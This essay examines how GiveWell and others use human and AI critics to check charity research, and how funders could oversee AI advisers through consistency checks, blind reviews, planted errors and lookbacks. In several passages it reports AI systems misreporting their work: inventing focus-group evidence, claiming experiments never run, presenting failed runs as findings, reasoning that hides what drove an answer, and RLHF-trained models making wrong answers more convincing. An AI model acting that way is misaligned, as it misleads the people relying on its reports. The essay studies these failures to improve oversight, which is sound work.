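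| The Unjournal | Reviewers chosen by neither the authors nor a charity | The working paper | Payment for a public review |

The main objection to these checks is that reviewers often share the evaluator's assumptions, data and social circle. Suppose five reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a mistake. If they work independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice it. But if they all trust the same faulty survey, adding more reviewers may not help.

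The Founders Pledge researcher's move to GiveWell suggests that the field is small. Nine outside experts took part in GiveWell's red teaming. GiveWell disclosed that one of them, Justin Cohen, worked for the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which GiveWell funds. Another, Kenneth Brown, had once advised Helen Keller Intl, whose vitamin A programme he reviewed.

People who understand a programme well enough to criticise it have usually worked with the organisations involved. Contestants who knew the nets model only from its spreadsheet mistakenly reported an error in it. Justin Cohen's employer received GiveWell funding, but he still told GiveWell that its assumptions about how long nets last looked too optimistic. Another expert agreed, and GiveWell lowered its estimates.

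Ties like these are a bigger problem when a reviewer's overall judgement matters more than any fact GiveWell can check. Brown thought vitamin A was cost-effective where children lack it. Christine Benn, a Danish professor of global health, thought the possible harms of mass campaigns cancelled out the benefits and that GiveWell should not make them a top priority. If she is right, her objection matters more than most of the 14 issues.

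Benn's evidence included an unpublished analysis of data from three places, with a range from 14% fewer deaths to 47% more. GiveWell decided not to use it, partly because the data did not come from randomised trials and the range included GiveWell's own estimate. That was reasonable, but GiveWell was judging an objection to its own recommendation. A panel with no stake in the answer could at least say publicly whether it agreed with GiveWell's decision.

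### Errors that reviewers could not see

The reviewers were good at finding problems in documents, such as outdated assumptions and inconsistent inputs. In its analysis of a grant for malaria medicine in Uganda, GiveWell had included the cost of an extra round of treatment but not its benefit, so it estimated cost-effectiveness at 8.8x instead of about 10.3x. Experts also knew things that would be hard to learn from desk research. Two of them separately pointed out that the Global Fund allocates money by disease, so malaria money freed up by GiveWell will not go to HIV.

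The red teamers could still miss important problems in the written evidence. Someone told GiveWell only after the red teaming that the main review of vitamin A trials showed signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results may never have been published.

Romer and Romer Present studied the chlorine dispenser model closely in 2022, after GiveWell had recommended its large grant. They questioned the effect on deaths, the ages of the children saved and the treatment of future costs, among other things. GiveWell expected these criticisms to change its estimate by 5% to 10%. Independent surveyors later found about 70% fewer users than Evidence Action had reported, which the contestants could not have discovered from the spreadsheet.

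The red team noticed that GiveWell rarely checked charities' figures against outside data, and GiveWell now lists the dispenser survey as part of its response. But the team's own quick checks were reassuring. It found that Helen Keller's coverage figures roughly matched national surveys, though GiveWell's later lookback reported differences in several countries.

Even when reviewers identify the right thing to measure, measuring it may cost too much. The red team wanted better data on how many children lack vitamin A. GiveWell thinks a survey would cost $1.5 million to $4 million per country and has not paid for one. Even the low end of that range is 27% of the $5.5 million that Helen Keller spent in Nigeria over the two years GiveWell reviewed, whereas the dispenser survey cost about 1.4% of the grant it was used to check. GiveWell is looking for cheaper options, such as testing existing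 blood samples.

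## AI models as critics of GiveWell's research

GiveWell spent about 400 hours red teaming each of its top charities, which would be hard to justify for a smaller programme. From May to September 2025 it tried using AI models as the critics instead. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) puts the human time at about 75 minutes per programme, with 15 minutes to set up the run and an hour to read the output. Researchers judged each critique by whether it deserved more work, so they didn't have to wait for a trial or a net campaign to finish.

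### How the experiment worked

At first, staff gave a model one of GiveWell's published reports and asked for criticism. Much of the output repeated the report, exaggerated, or raised academic points that didn't affect the estimate. Staff then worked out a longer procedure by trial and error.

An AI research tool wrote a 15 to 20 page summary of the academic literature on a programme. Staff gave this summary to a model, along with GiveWell's report and internal material such as grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts. The prompt told the model to list 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them. The model then had to check whether each was already in the report, estimate how much it might change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. The prompt also included questions to encourage less obvious ideas, such as what people in the target community would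 say about why the programme won't work. The researchers responsible for the programme then read the results and picked out anything worth investigating.

GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and thought ChatGPT produced the most consistently useful critiques. GiveWell isn't sure which parts of the prompt helped.

### What the models found

Researchers thought about 15% of the critiques were useful. The rest were unlikely to change GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work.

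| Programme | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Malnutrition treatment | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis tests and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | at least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Mosquito nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

Excluding seasonal malaria medicine, where GiveWell tried three versions of the method, researchers chose 14 of about 85 critiques (16%). Only six of the 85 (7%) were both useful and new to them. Each new idea still took little staff time, very roughly an hour, not counting the time spent developing the prompts.

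By December 2025, staff had the informal impression that about 30% of critiques were relevant, mainly because those from newer models contained fewer made-up details and were closer to what GiveWell was looking for. Staff had not systematically repeated the test.

One of the best new critiques was about malnutrition treatment. GiveWell estimates the benefit of treatment partly from children's weight at admission and discharge, but measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and errors in the scales. Suppose a programme admits children under 7.9 kg, and a child who usually weighs 8 kg weighs 7.8 kg at screening. At the next weighing the child will probably weigh about 8 kg even without treatment, and the records will show a 200-gram gain. Some children would also have recovered naturally. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate, although its model also leaves out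 some benefits of treatment, such as antibiotics and medical referrals. It began looking for another way to model the programme.

Another new critique was that syphilis tests can produce many false positives where the disease is rare, which GiveWell had not explicitly modelled. If 2% of pregnant women are infected and the test is wrong for 5% of the others, testing 1,000 women will find at most 20 real cases and give about 49 false positives. Anyone can check this arithmetic without trusting the AI model that raised the critique.

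### Sound concerns and invented evidence

Other critiques depended on evidence that didn't exist. One was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. The model cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024, but it couldn't support the claim when staff asked about them, and a quick literature search found nothing. GiveWell still thinks the concern is plausible and plans to ask local officials and experts about it, since delaying piped water by even two years could do substantial harm.

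Most people would stop listening to a human critic who had made up a focus group. GiveWell kept the AI's idea and discarded the made-up evidence, which is reasonable if readers return to what they would have believed without that evidence. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that dispensers delay piped water, and moved to 40% after reading about the focus groups, should return to about 10%. In practice, people can easily remember a worrying claim and forget that nothing supported it.

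The models also often produced estimates without a solid basis, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness. A fall that large would take a grant from 7x to below GiveWell's 6x bar, so a reader who believed the estimate might turn down a good grant. GiveWell thinks this probably happened because the models couldn't work with its spreadsheets. According to Brendan Phillips of GiveWell, the most complex spreadsheets often have over 1,500 lines and ten tabs.

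These guesses may also have affected which critiques GiveWell saw, because the model was prompted to choose its final critiques partly by their effect on cost-effectiveness. If it couldn't estimate those effects, it may have dropped some of the most important critiques before anyone read them.

### Problems that staff already knew about

Researchers had already thought of 11 of the 17 useful critiques but had not included them in the material they gave the model. This overlap is the most informative check in the experiment because staff could compare the model's critiques with their own concerns, which it hadn't seen, without waiting for results from the field.

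For seasonal malaria medicine, a separate team of GiveWell researchers was spending several weeks looking for problems with monitoring, delivery and costs. The model raised some of the same problems. One was that GiveWell relies on parents' reports about the second and third doses, which they give at home, because health workers supervise only the first day's dose. An external reviewer had independently given high priority to another risk the model raised, that adding malaria vaccine doses could overstretch health workers.

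A reader of GiveWell's forum post objected that the model might have learned about these problems from GiveWell's writing during training. Phillips replied that the problems weren't in GiveWell's public writing on those topics either. That rules out simple copying from GiveWell, but other people had written about many of the same problems. For instance, the World Health Organization's water guidelines discuss the harmful by-products of chlorination, one of the 11 problems. The check therefore shows that a model can usefully connect published knowledge to a particular programme, but not that it can identify a problem nobody has written about.

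The 11 matches also don't show how many of the staff's concerns the model missed. Finding 11 of 20 unwritten concerns across the six programmes would be impressive, but if staff had 100, the model missed nearly nine out of ten. Researchers may also have believed they already had a concern when they had only just read it, since a sensible idea easily feels familiar. GiveWell could avoid both problems by having staff list their concerns before running the model, then counting the misses as well as the matches.

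Even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with GiveWell's staff. Both could make the same mistake if they relied on the same faulty studies. The check is also little help in judging the six new critiques, which GiveWell would most like to trust. GiveWell expects AI critics to be most valuable in areas it has studied less, but staff will have fewer known problems there to test them against.

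None of the four water critiques that researchers chose was about whether Evidence Action was counting dispenser users correctly. That isn't necessarily a failure, because GiveWell already doubted the figures and had told the model not to repeat what was in its documents. A model can at least suggest what to measure. For malaria medicine, the model recommended blood tests to check whether children had taken the later doses. GiveWell already knew about the problem, and by August 2026 it was funding such tests in Burkina Faso.

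### How far to trust the 15%

The researchers who judged the critiques were mostly reviewing criticism of their own work. They were well placed to spot misunderstandings, which were common, as the models often criticized data that GiveWell doesn't use. But researchers can also call a criticism a misunderstanding to avoid dealing with it. GiveWell could ask someone from another team to review a sample of the rejected critiques. If even 10% of the roughly 71 rejected critiques on topics other than seasonal malaria medicine proved useful, there would be about 21 useful critiques instead of 14.

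Staff also called a critique "useful" if it was worth investigating, even if it might be wrong. One critique was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to nets. Staff thought this was plausible, but they don't know whether better housing makes nets more or less effective. A net might reduce mosquito bites from 12 a night to three in a poor house, and from three to none in a better one. It would prevent more bites in the poor house but might prevent more deaths in the better one. The critique also made staff worry more generally that conditions have changed since the trials, because 18 of the 23 studies in the review they rely on took place before 2000.

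Another reader asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the same time reading the literature. GiveWell hasn't rigorously compared the two approaches. Phillips thought the AI method was worth the time for syphilis and family planning, where GiveWell had done less research, but not for nets or vaccinations. The model found studies on syphilis that GiveWell hadn't seen, including evidence that fewer than 20% of male partners get treated, which makes women more likely to be reinfected. GiveWell later searched for studies itself and found some that the AI had missed.

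Critiques per hour is a poor measure for comparing AI with people because it ignores how much each critique matters. GiveWell's human red team found 14 issues in about 1,600 hours, while the models produced 17 useful critiques for roughly eight hours of staff time. But GiveWell credits the human team's work with changing tens of millions of dollars in grants, and didn't expect major changes from the AI critiques. The human team could also question experts and follow up its own ideas. A fairer comparison would give a researcher 75 minutes with the same documents and have someone judge both sets of critiques without knowing which set came from the AI. The Unjournal has begun comparing AI and human reviews of research papers. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* reports that the AI found some of the problems human reviewers had raised, along with many others that someone would need to check.

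### An outside attempt with several agents

GiveWell had invited others to try better methods. A developer who posts as Tsondo argued in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) that the problems with GiveWell's own method came from giving one model too much to do at once. Tsondo's system uses several AI agents and cost about $30 to run on water chlorination. It splits the programme into narrow topics and gives each to a separate agent, with notes on what GiveWell already takes into account. Another agent checks every factual claim and citation, and another tests how each critique would affect GiveWell's spreadsheet. Two more then argue about whether each critique is sound.

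The system produced 31 critiques, of which 30 passed the fact check and 28 survived the argument. Tsondo compared this 90% survival rate with GiveWell's 15–30% and reported no invented citations. Checking citations separately is a sensible way to guard against inventions like the imaginary focus groups, and linking each critique to a spreadsheet input should prevent some of the unfounded percentages.

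However, the 90% and the 15% measure different things. GiveWell's figure is the share of critiques that its researchers thought worth investigating, while Tsondo's is the share that passed the system's own filters. GiveWell had found that AI was no help in filtering its own output, and Tsondo acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient. One of the four findings that Tsondo's system rated as critical was that chlorine doesn't kill *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. GiveWell's original AI output had included this too, but it wasn't among the four critiques that GiveWell's researchers chose. They might have been wrong to leave it out, but the example shows that the system's ratings of importance can differ from the researchers' judgement.

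It is also unclear how much the design helped, because Tsondo used Claude, while GiveWell's best results came from ChatGPT. When a reader asked about this, Tsondo answered that any decent model would have done the same. An easy test would be to run both designs on the same model and ask GiveWell's researchers to rate the results blind.

Phillips replied that GiveWell had since built a multi-agent system of its own, which performed better than the one in its report. Most of the new system's agents act as different kinds of critic, and a few check quality. Phillips gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much better it is.

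### Critics and error-checkers in 2026

Developers have since replaced all three models in the original experiment with stronger ones, so its 15% is a poor guide to what a critic could do now. After publishing the results, Phillips expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. In June, Cohen said in a GiveWell webinar that the models had become much better at spotting potential flaws. In August, GiveWell still described its success with AI critiques as "more limited" than with another tool that looks for errors in cost-effectiveness models. Cohen's and GiveWell's statements could both be true if the critics had improved a lot from a low starting point.

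The error-checking tool does work that used to require tedious staff review, though people still oversee it. It may have done better partly because its answers are easier to check. If it reports that a formula includes the cost of an extra round of malaria medicine but not the benefit, as one of GiveWell's models once did, a researcher can confirm the error by looking at the formula. Investigating whether housing has changed the value of nets could take months. GiveWell could also test the tool on old spreadsheets with errors that staff later found, measuring how many of those errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

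GiveWell uses AI for more routine work too. AI tools helped analyse child deaths in the Congo and processed transcripts of interviews about net campaigns there. Staff used Claude Code to build a tool that downloads national health survey data and lets researchers search it. GiveWell has also begun drafting grant pages with AI and testing whether AI can track new research on one or two programmes.

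Coefficient Giving has gone further in using AI to prepare grants. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes one tool that gathers information and drafts write-ups, and another that turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness calculation, which a grant investigator still has to review. Webster warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text. Reviewers should check where each of a calculation's inputs came from before they look at the result.

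## Judging AI advice before its results are known

GiveWell's researchers could judge most of the AI critiques quickly, because they knew the programmes and only had to decide which ideas to follow up. Judging a whole recommendation from an AI is harder. Suppose a foundation asks a model how to spend $10 million, and the model recommends supplying low-sodium salt to older adults in a country with many stroke deaths. Nobody will know for ten years how many deaths the salt prevented. By then the foundation may have acted on thousands of other recommendations from the same model or its successors.

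If staff redid every analysis themselves, they would hardly need the AI. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI work that they can't fully check. Researchers usually test a method on questions whose answers they know but hide from the supervisor. This shows how well the method works on those questions, but not whether it would work in the salt case.

### Marking the work as an employer would

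One approach is to ask experts whether they would accept the work from a colleague. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, listed the requirements its own employees' work has to meet and graded six models against them by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the full standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A foundation that chose an AI adviser by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

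An average of 65% or 82% doesn't show whether anyone can rely on the conclusion, because a single mistake could make a report worthless even if its arithmetic and charts are right. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind from an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

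Epoch's result also slightly understates what AI can do. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had removed another task, drawing basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

Experts can judge more deeply if they have already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers on a conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

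The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small early experiments and presented weak negative results as findings. An adviser with the same habit might reject a good grant because one small trial found no effect.

These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would avoid this, but its outcome can depend on who does the reviewing. When NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their coauthors to predict the results. Most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this rarely happened. This suggests that even people who study AI find it hard to predict where an AI adviser will go wrong.

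*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers more cases. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, along with conditions the follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

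Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of this kind, so the rate probably depends a lot on the agents and the task. It is still worth checking for, because someone can compare a report with the agent's records without knowing much about strokes.

### Decisions with quick results

Another approach is to test an adviser on decisions whose results arrive within days. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts they recruited attempted each task under the same conditions, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard.

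Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model that efficient would need about 17. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much. This is good evidence that an AI can make better research decisions than an expert when feedback is fast and clear.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks because they were easy to verify. On four of them, they also hid the scoring method and gave the model no scores to learn from. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks this could be chance, and the experts had not worked under the same restrictions. But the salt recommendation is much more like the tests without scores, since nobody can tell the adviser after each draft how many deaths that draft would prevent.

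The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An adviser that treats medical trials the same way will trust noisy results too much, the mistake GiveWell's replicability adjustment is meant to prevent.

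Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have averaged at least 0.21 because of random variation. The models' average error was about halfway between the two. A foundation could run a similar test with trials whose results are due soon.

### Using AI to judge AI

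A foundation could save staff time by having one AI model review another's advice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had strong views on 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would do that well about 3% of the time.

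*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging pitches for management research, while models trained for the study on journals' publication decisions did better. A model can apparently learn what editors like but, as in GiveWell's test, matching the experts doesn't make it right. If editors' decisions are as noisy as those at NeurIPS, or follow fashion, the model may learn the noise or the fashion too.

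The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers could recognise a good paper or would reject any paper. The foundation could test this by including some strong recommendations in the batch.

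It should also hide who wrote what, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and software checked the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges and got mixed results on questions where the debaters had no extra text to quote.

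Two debaters could help a busy programme officer judge the salt grant by quoting the trials, but neither could quote a document that shows what the government would have done without the grant.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and nobody has to wait ten years to find out. Suppose the adviser gives a 60% chance that the salt will cut deaths by at least 8%. In separate conversations, it gives a 50% chance that average blood pressure will fall by at least three points in the first year. It also says that the chance of the 8% cut is 70% if blood pressure falls that much and 30% if it doesn't. Together, these answers imply a different figure for the 8% cut:

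(50% × 70%) + (50% × 30%) = 50%

The adviser can't believe both 50% and 60%, so the foundation should find out which of its answers to change.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated ten checks of this kind. They measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores, the measure of accuracy that Open Philanthropy used for its own predictions. The correlation was above 0.9 on some checks, including one that compares the chance that two events both happen with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so people can use them years before the answers are known.

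The models in that study are now old, and although more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, removing a forecaster's contradictions doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that corrected some types of contradiction, but it improved neither the accuracy of the forecasts nor their consistency on other checks.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. They trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind each, and to revise the forecasts together.

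| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers until they are consistent | −2.8% | all |
| Ask a language model without special training | +4.0% | all |
| Small trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | 83% to 86% |

Two of these methods removed every contradiction, but one of the two also made the forecasts less accurate. An adviser could hold the same mistaken view about salt in every conversation and pass every consistency check. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding bad advice than for confirming that advice is good.

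Researchers also disagree about how common contradictions are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle related forecasts reliably. The findings may differ partly because Yuan and colleagues put each question to the forecaster separately, which makes it harder for a model to give consistent answers.

### Stated reasons and what drove the answer

When Yuan and colleagues removed the forecaster's reasoning from their method, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So the reasoning must contain useful information, but that doesn't mean it produced the forecast. Sempere had a similar problem with Open Philanthropy's published reasons and could only ask the staff. With a model, people can also change one thing and see whether the answer changes.

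In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a foundation can repeat the test on its own AI adviser.

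For instance, staff could submit the same brief 40 times, adding to 20 of the copies a sentence that says the foundation's chair is very keen on salt. If the adviser recommends the grant in 10 of the 20 ordinary runs and 18 of the 20 altered ones, the sentence probably made a difference. Written reasons that never mention the chair would then be incomplete, even if they met Muehlhauser's standard of reasoning transparency.

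This only reveals influences that someone thinks to vary. If training has made the model generally favour cheap health programmes, all 40 runs will share that tendency.

### A $10 million recommendation

The foundation can also put the recommendation through the practices that charity evaluators use. The grant would supply salt to 200,000 older adults for ten years at $5 a year each. The adviser expects 10% of them, or 20,000 people, to die of strokes or heart disease in that time without the programme. It thinks that 80% will use the salt, that 5% would have switched to it anyway, and that it cuts users' risk of dying by 12%:

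20,000 × (80% − 5%) × 12% = 1,800 deaths averted

That is about $5,600 per death averted, and the foundation is willing to pay up to $10,000. Here is how the estimate might change:

| | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's estimate | 1,800 | $5,600 |
| With a discount for weak evidence | 1,200 | $8,300 |
| With the discount, if 30% would have switched anyway | 800 | $12,500 |
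| With the discount, if only 45% use the salt | 640 | $15,600 |
| With all three changes | 240 | $41,700 |

Writing out the model lets staff catch mistakes in its structure. The adviser might have counted ten years of benefits and only one year of costs, or forgotten that some people would switch anyway. But staff can't tell from the model alone whether the 12% effect is correct.

A discount for weak evidence allows for the chance that the trial was lucky. If the foundation gives equal weight to the trial's 12% and its own prior of 4%, its estimate is 8%. Staff should choose the weights before they see whether the grant passes. They shouldn't let the adviser choose them, because it could pick weights that keep the cost just below $10,000.

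Forecasts with deadlines can reveal whether an AI adviser is overconfident. For example, it might give an 80% chance that a salt program will reach 150,000 people within a year. An adviser that works on hundreds of grants will soon have made enough of these forecasts to judge. As with human grantmakers, someone other than the adviser should choose which questions it forecasts.

To check whether people eat the salt, the foundation can pay outside surveyors to visit a random sample of households after a year and test people's urine for sodium. The distributor's own figures could be as badly biased as Evidence Action's were for chlorine dispensers, and an adviser that relied on them would repeat the error. If the survey takes the same share of the grant as the dispenser survey did, it will cost about $140,000.

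A blind second review can catch local facts the adviser missed. The reviewer gets the same brief but not the adviser's answer, and estimates each input independently. Suppose the adviser estimated that 5% of people would switch salt anyway. A reviewer who had heard that the health ministry plans its own salt subsidy might estimate 30%. If that reviewer had seen the adviser's 5% first, they might have settled on 10%.

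Finally, before anyone knows how the grant is going, the foundation should set a date for a lookback, perhaps in year three. By then it can check the real costs and whether the ministry introduced its subsidy. A lookback is more useful for an AI adviser than for a single programme officer if the adviser has made the same mistake elsewhere. Like GiveWell with vitamin A, an adviser might use the same mistaken 5% in perhaps 300 grants, and one lookback could lead staff to correct them all.

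These practices help only if the foundation can still act on what it learns, so it should pay $1 million a year instead of $10 million at the start. If the survey finds that 45% of people use the salt, the foundation can stop after spending about $1.1 million. None of the practices would reveal within the first year that the salt has no effect on deaths.

Staff can't do this much work for thousands of recommendations, but they can examine a random sample in depth. Suppose they examine 50 out of 1,000. If 10% of the 1,000 have a serious flaw that staff would recognise, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample includes at least one. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% have such a flaw. But if just one of the 1,000 would be a disaster, there is only a 5% chance that it is in the sample, so staff should always fully check the largest and riskiest recommendations.

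### Cheap repeats and shared mistakes

People can ask an AI adviser the same question many times, which gives it a big advantage over a grantmaker. If it recommends the salt in 11 runs out of 20, the decision is close, however confident each answer sounds. Averaging the runs also helps: when Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, its Brier score improved by 6.6% and its contradictions fell by roughly half.

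Averaging only removes errors that differ between runs. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the foundation will see a misleading unanimous vote.

A model from another company may not be independent either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so this isn't very surprising. Human reviewers share assumptions too, as GiveWell's did. But the foundation can at least find a doctor who has worked in the country and never read the adviser's sources.

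People can also test an AI adviser on past decisions. For example, they could give it what GiveWell knew about No Lean Season in November 2017 and ask whether to recommend the programme. But the model's training data probably includes reports that the programme failed. Telling the model to ignore them won't reliably help, and Paleka and colleagues note that such tests are difficult when nobody knows what is in the training data.

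To avoid testing a model on results it has already seen, researchers can use questions that resolved after its training ended, as Yuan and colleagues did, or unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did. This is harder for decisions whose results take ten years, because a new model has probably seen any results that are already public. The best tests are upcoming results from old programmes, such as the fifth round of the Kenyan deworming survey. An AI adviser could predict those results now, although one noisy survey would be weak evidence about its judgement.

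Even a good record may soon be out of date. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements. A month later, Fable 5.2 met 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. A programme officer with ten years of good grants is still the same person, but the foundation will probably have replaced its AI adviser many times before the salt results arrive. The foundation can rerun the same tests on each new model, which is much faster than waiting for a new employee to build up a record.

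Skill at one kind of judgement may not transfer to another. In a discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, one of its creators doubted that improving a model on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would improve it much on others. Similarly, an adviser's good record on malaria nets may not carry over to its advice on salt programmes.

### When the checks reward persuasive writing

The most serious objection to judging AI advice by its process is that most of these practices produce documents, and a capable model can write a tidy spreadsheet, frank caveats and sensible forecasts for a bad grant as easily as for a good one. If its developer trains it on readers' approval, it may get better at satisfying readers without getting better at choosing grants.

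There is some evidence that training on human judgements can teach AI models to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then asked people to judge their answers in three to ten minutes. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Charities also learn what funders like to read, but they can't practise on thousands of judgements before sending a proposal, as a model can during training.

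Some checks don't depend on how well the adviser writes. A urine test for sodium, for example, gives the same result however eloquent the recommendation was. Good writing also can't change a forecast's score if someone else chose the question and scored it. The foundation can use the adviser's reasoning to decide what to measure, without treating it as evidence that the grant is good.

An evaluator can also plant errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them. Suppose staff plant 20 errors in a batch of AI recommendations, and reviewers catch 12 of them along with six real errors. If the real errors are about as hard to notice as the planted ones, the batch contained about ten real errors, and reviewers missed about four. That estimate is probably too low, because real errors may be harder to notice, especially if the AI's training has removed the obvious ones.

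Persuasive writing is also less dangerous if someone equally persuasive argues the other side. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But their debaters could quote a text that contained the answer, and there is no such text for many questions about a grant.

The reply is therefore much stronger for some parts of the salt recommendation than for others. Surveyors can measure how many people use the salt, but nobody can directly observe what the ministry would have done without the grant. The foundation could set its own default for inputs that can't be directly observed and let the adviser change it only with evidence that staff can check. This will sometimes lead it to reject a good grant. If the default is that 30% of people would switch anyway, and the adviser correctly estimates 5% but can't prove it, the foundation will turn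 down a programme that would have averted a death for $8,300.
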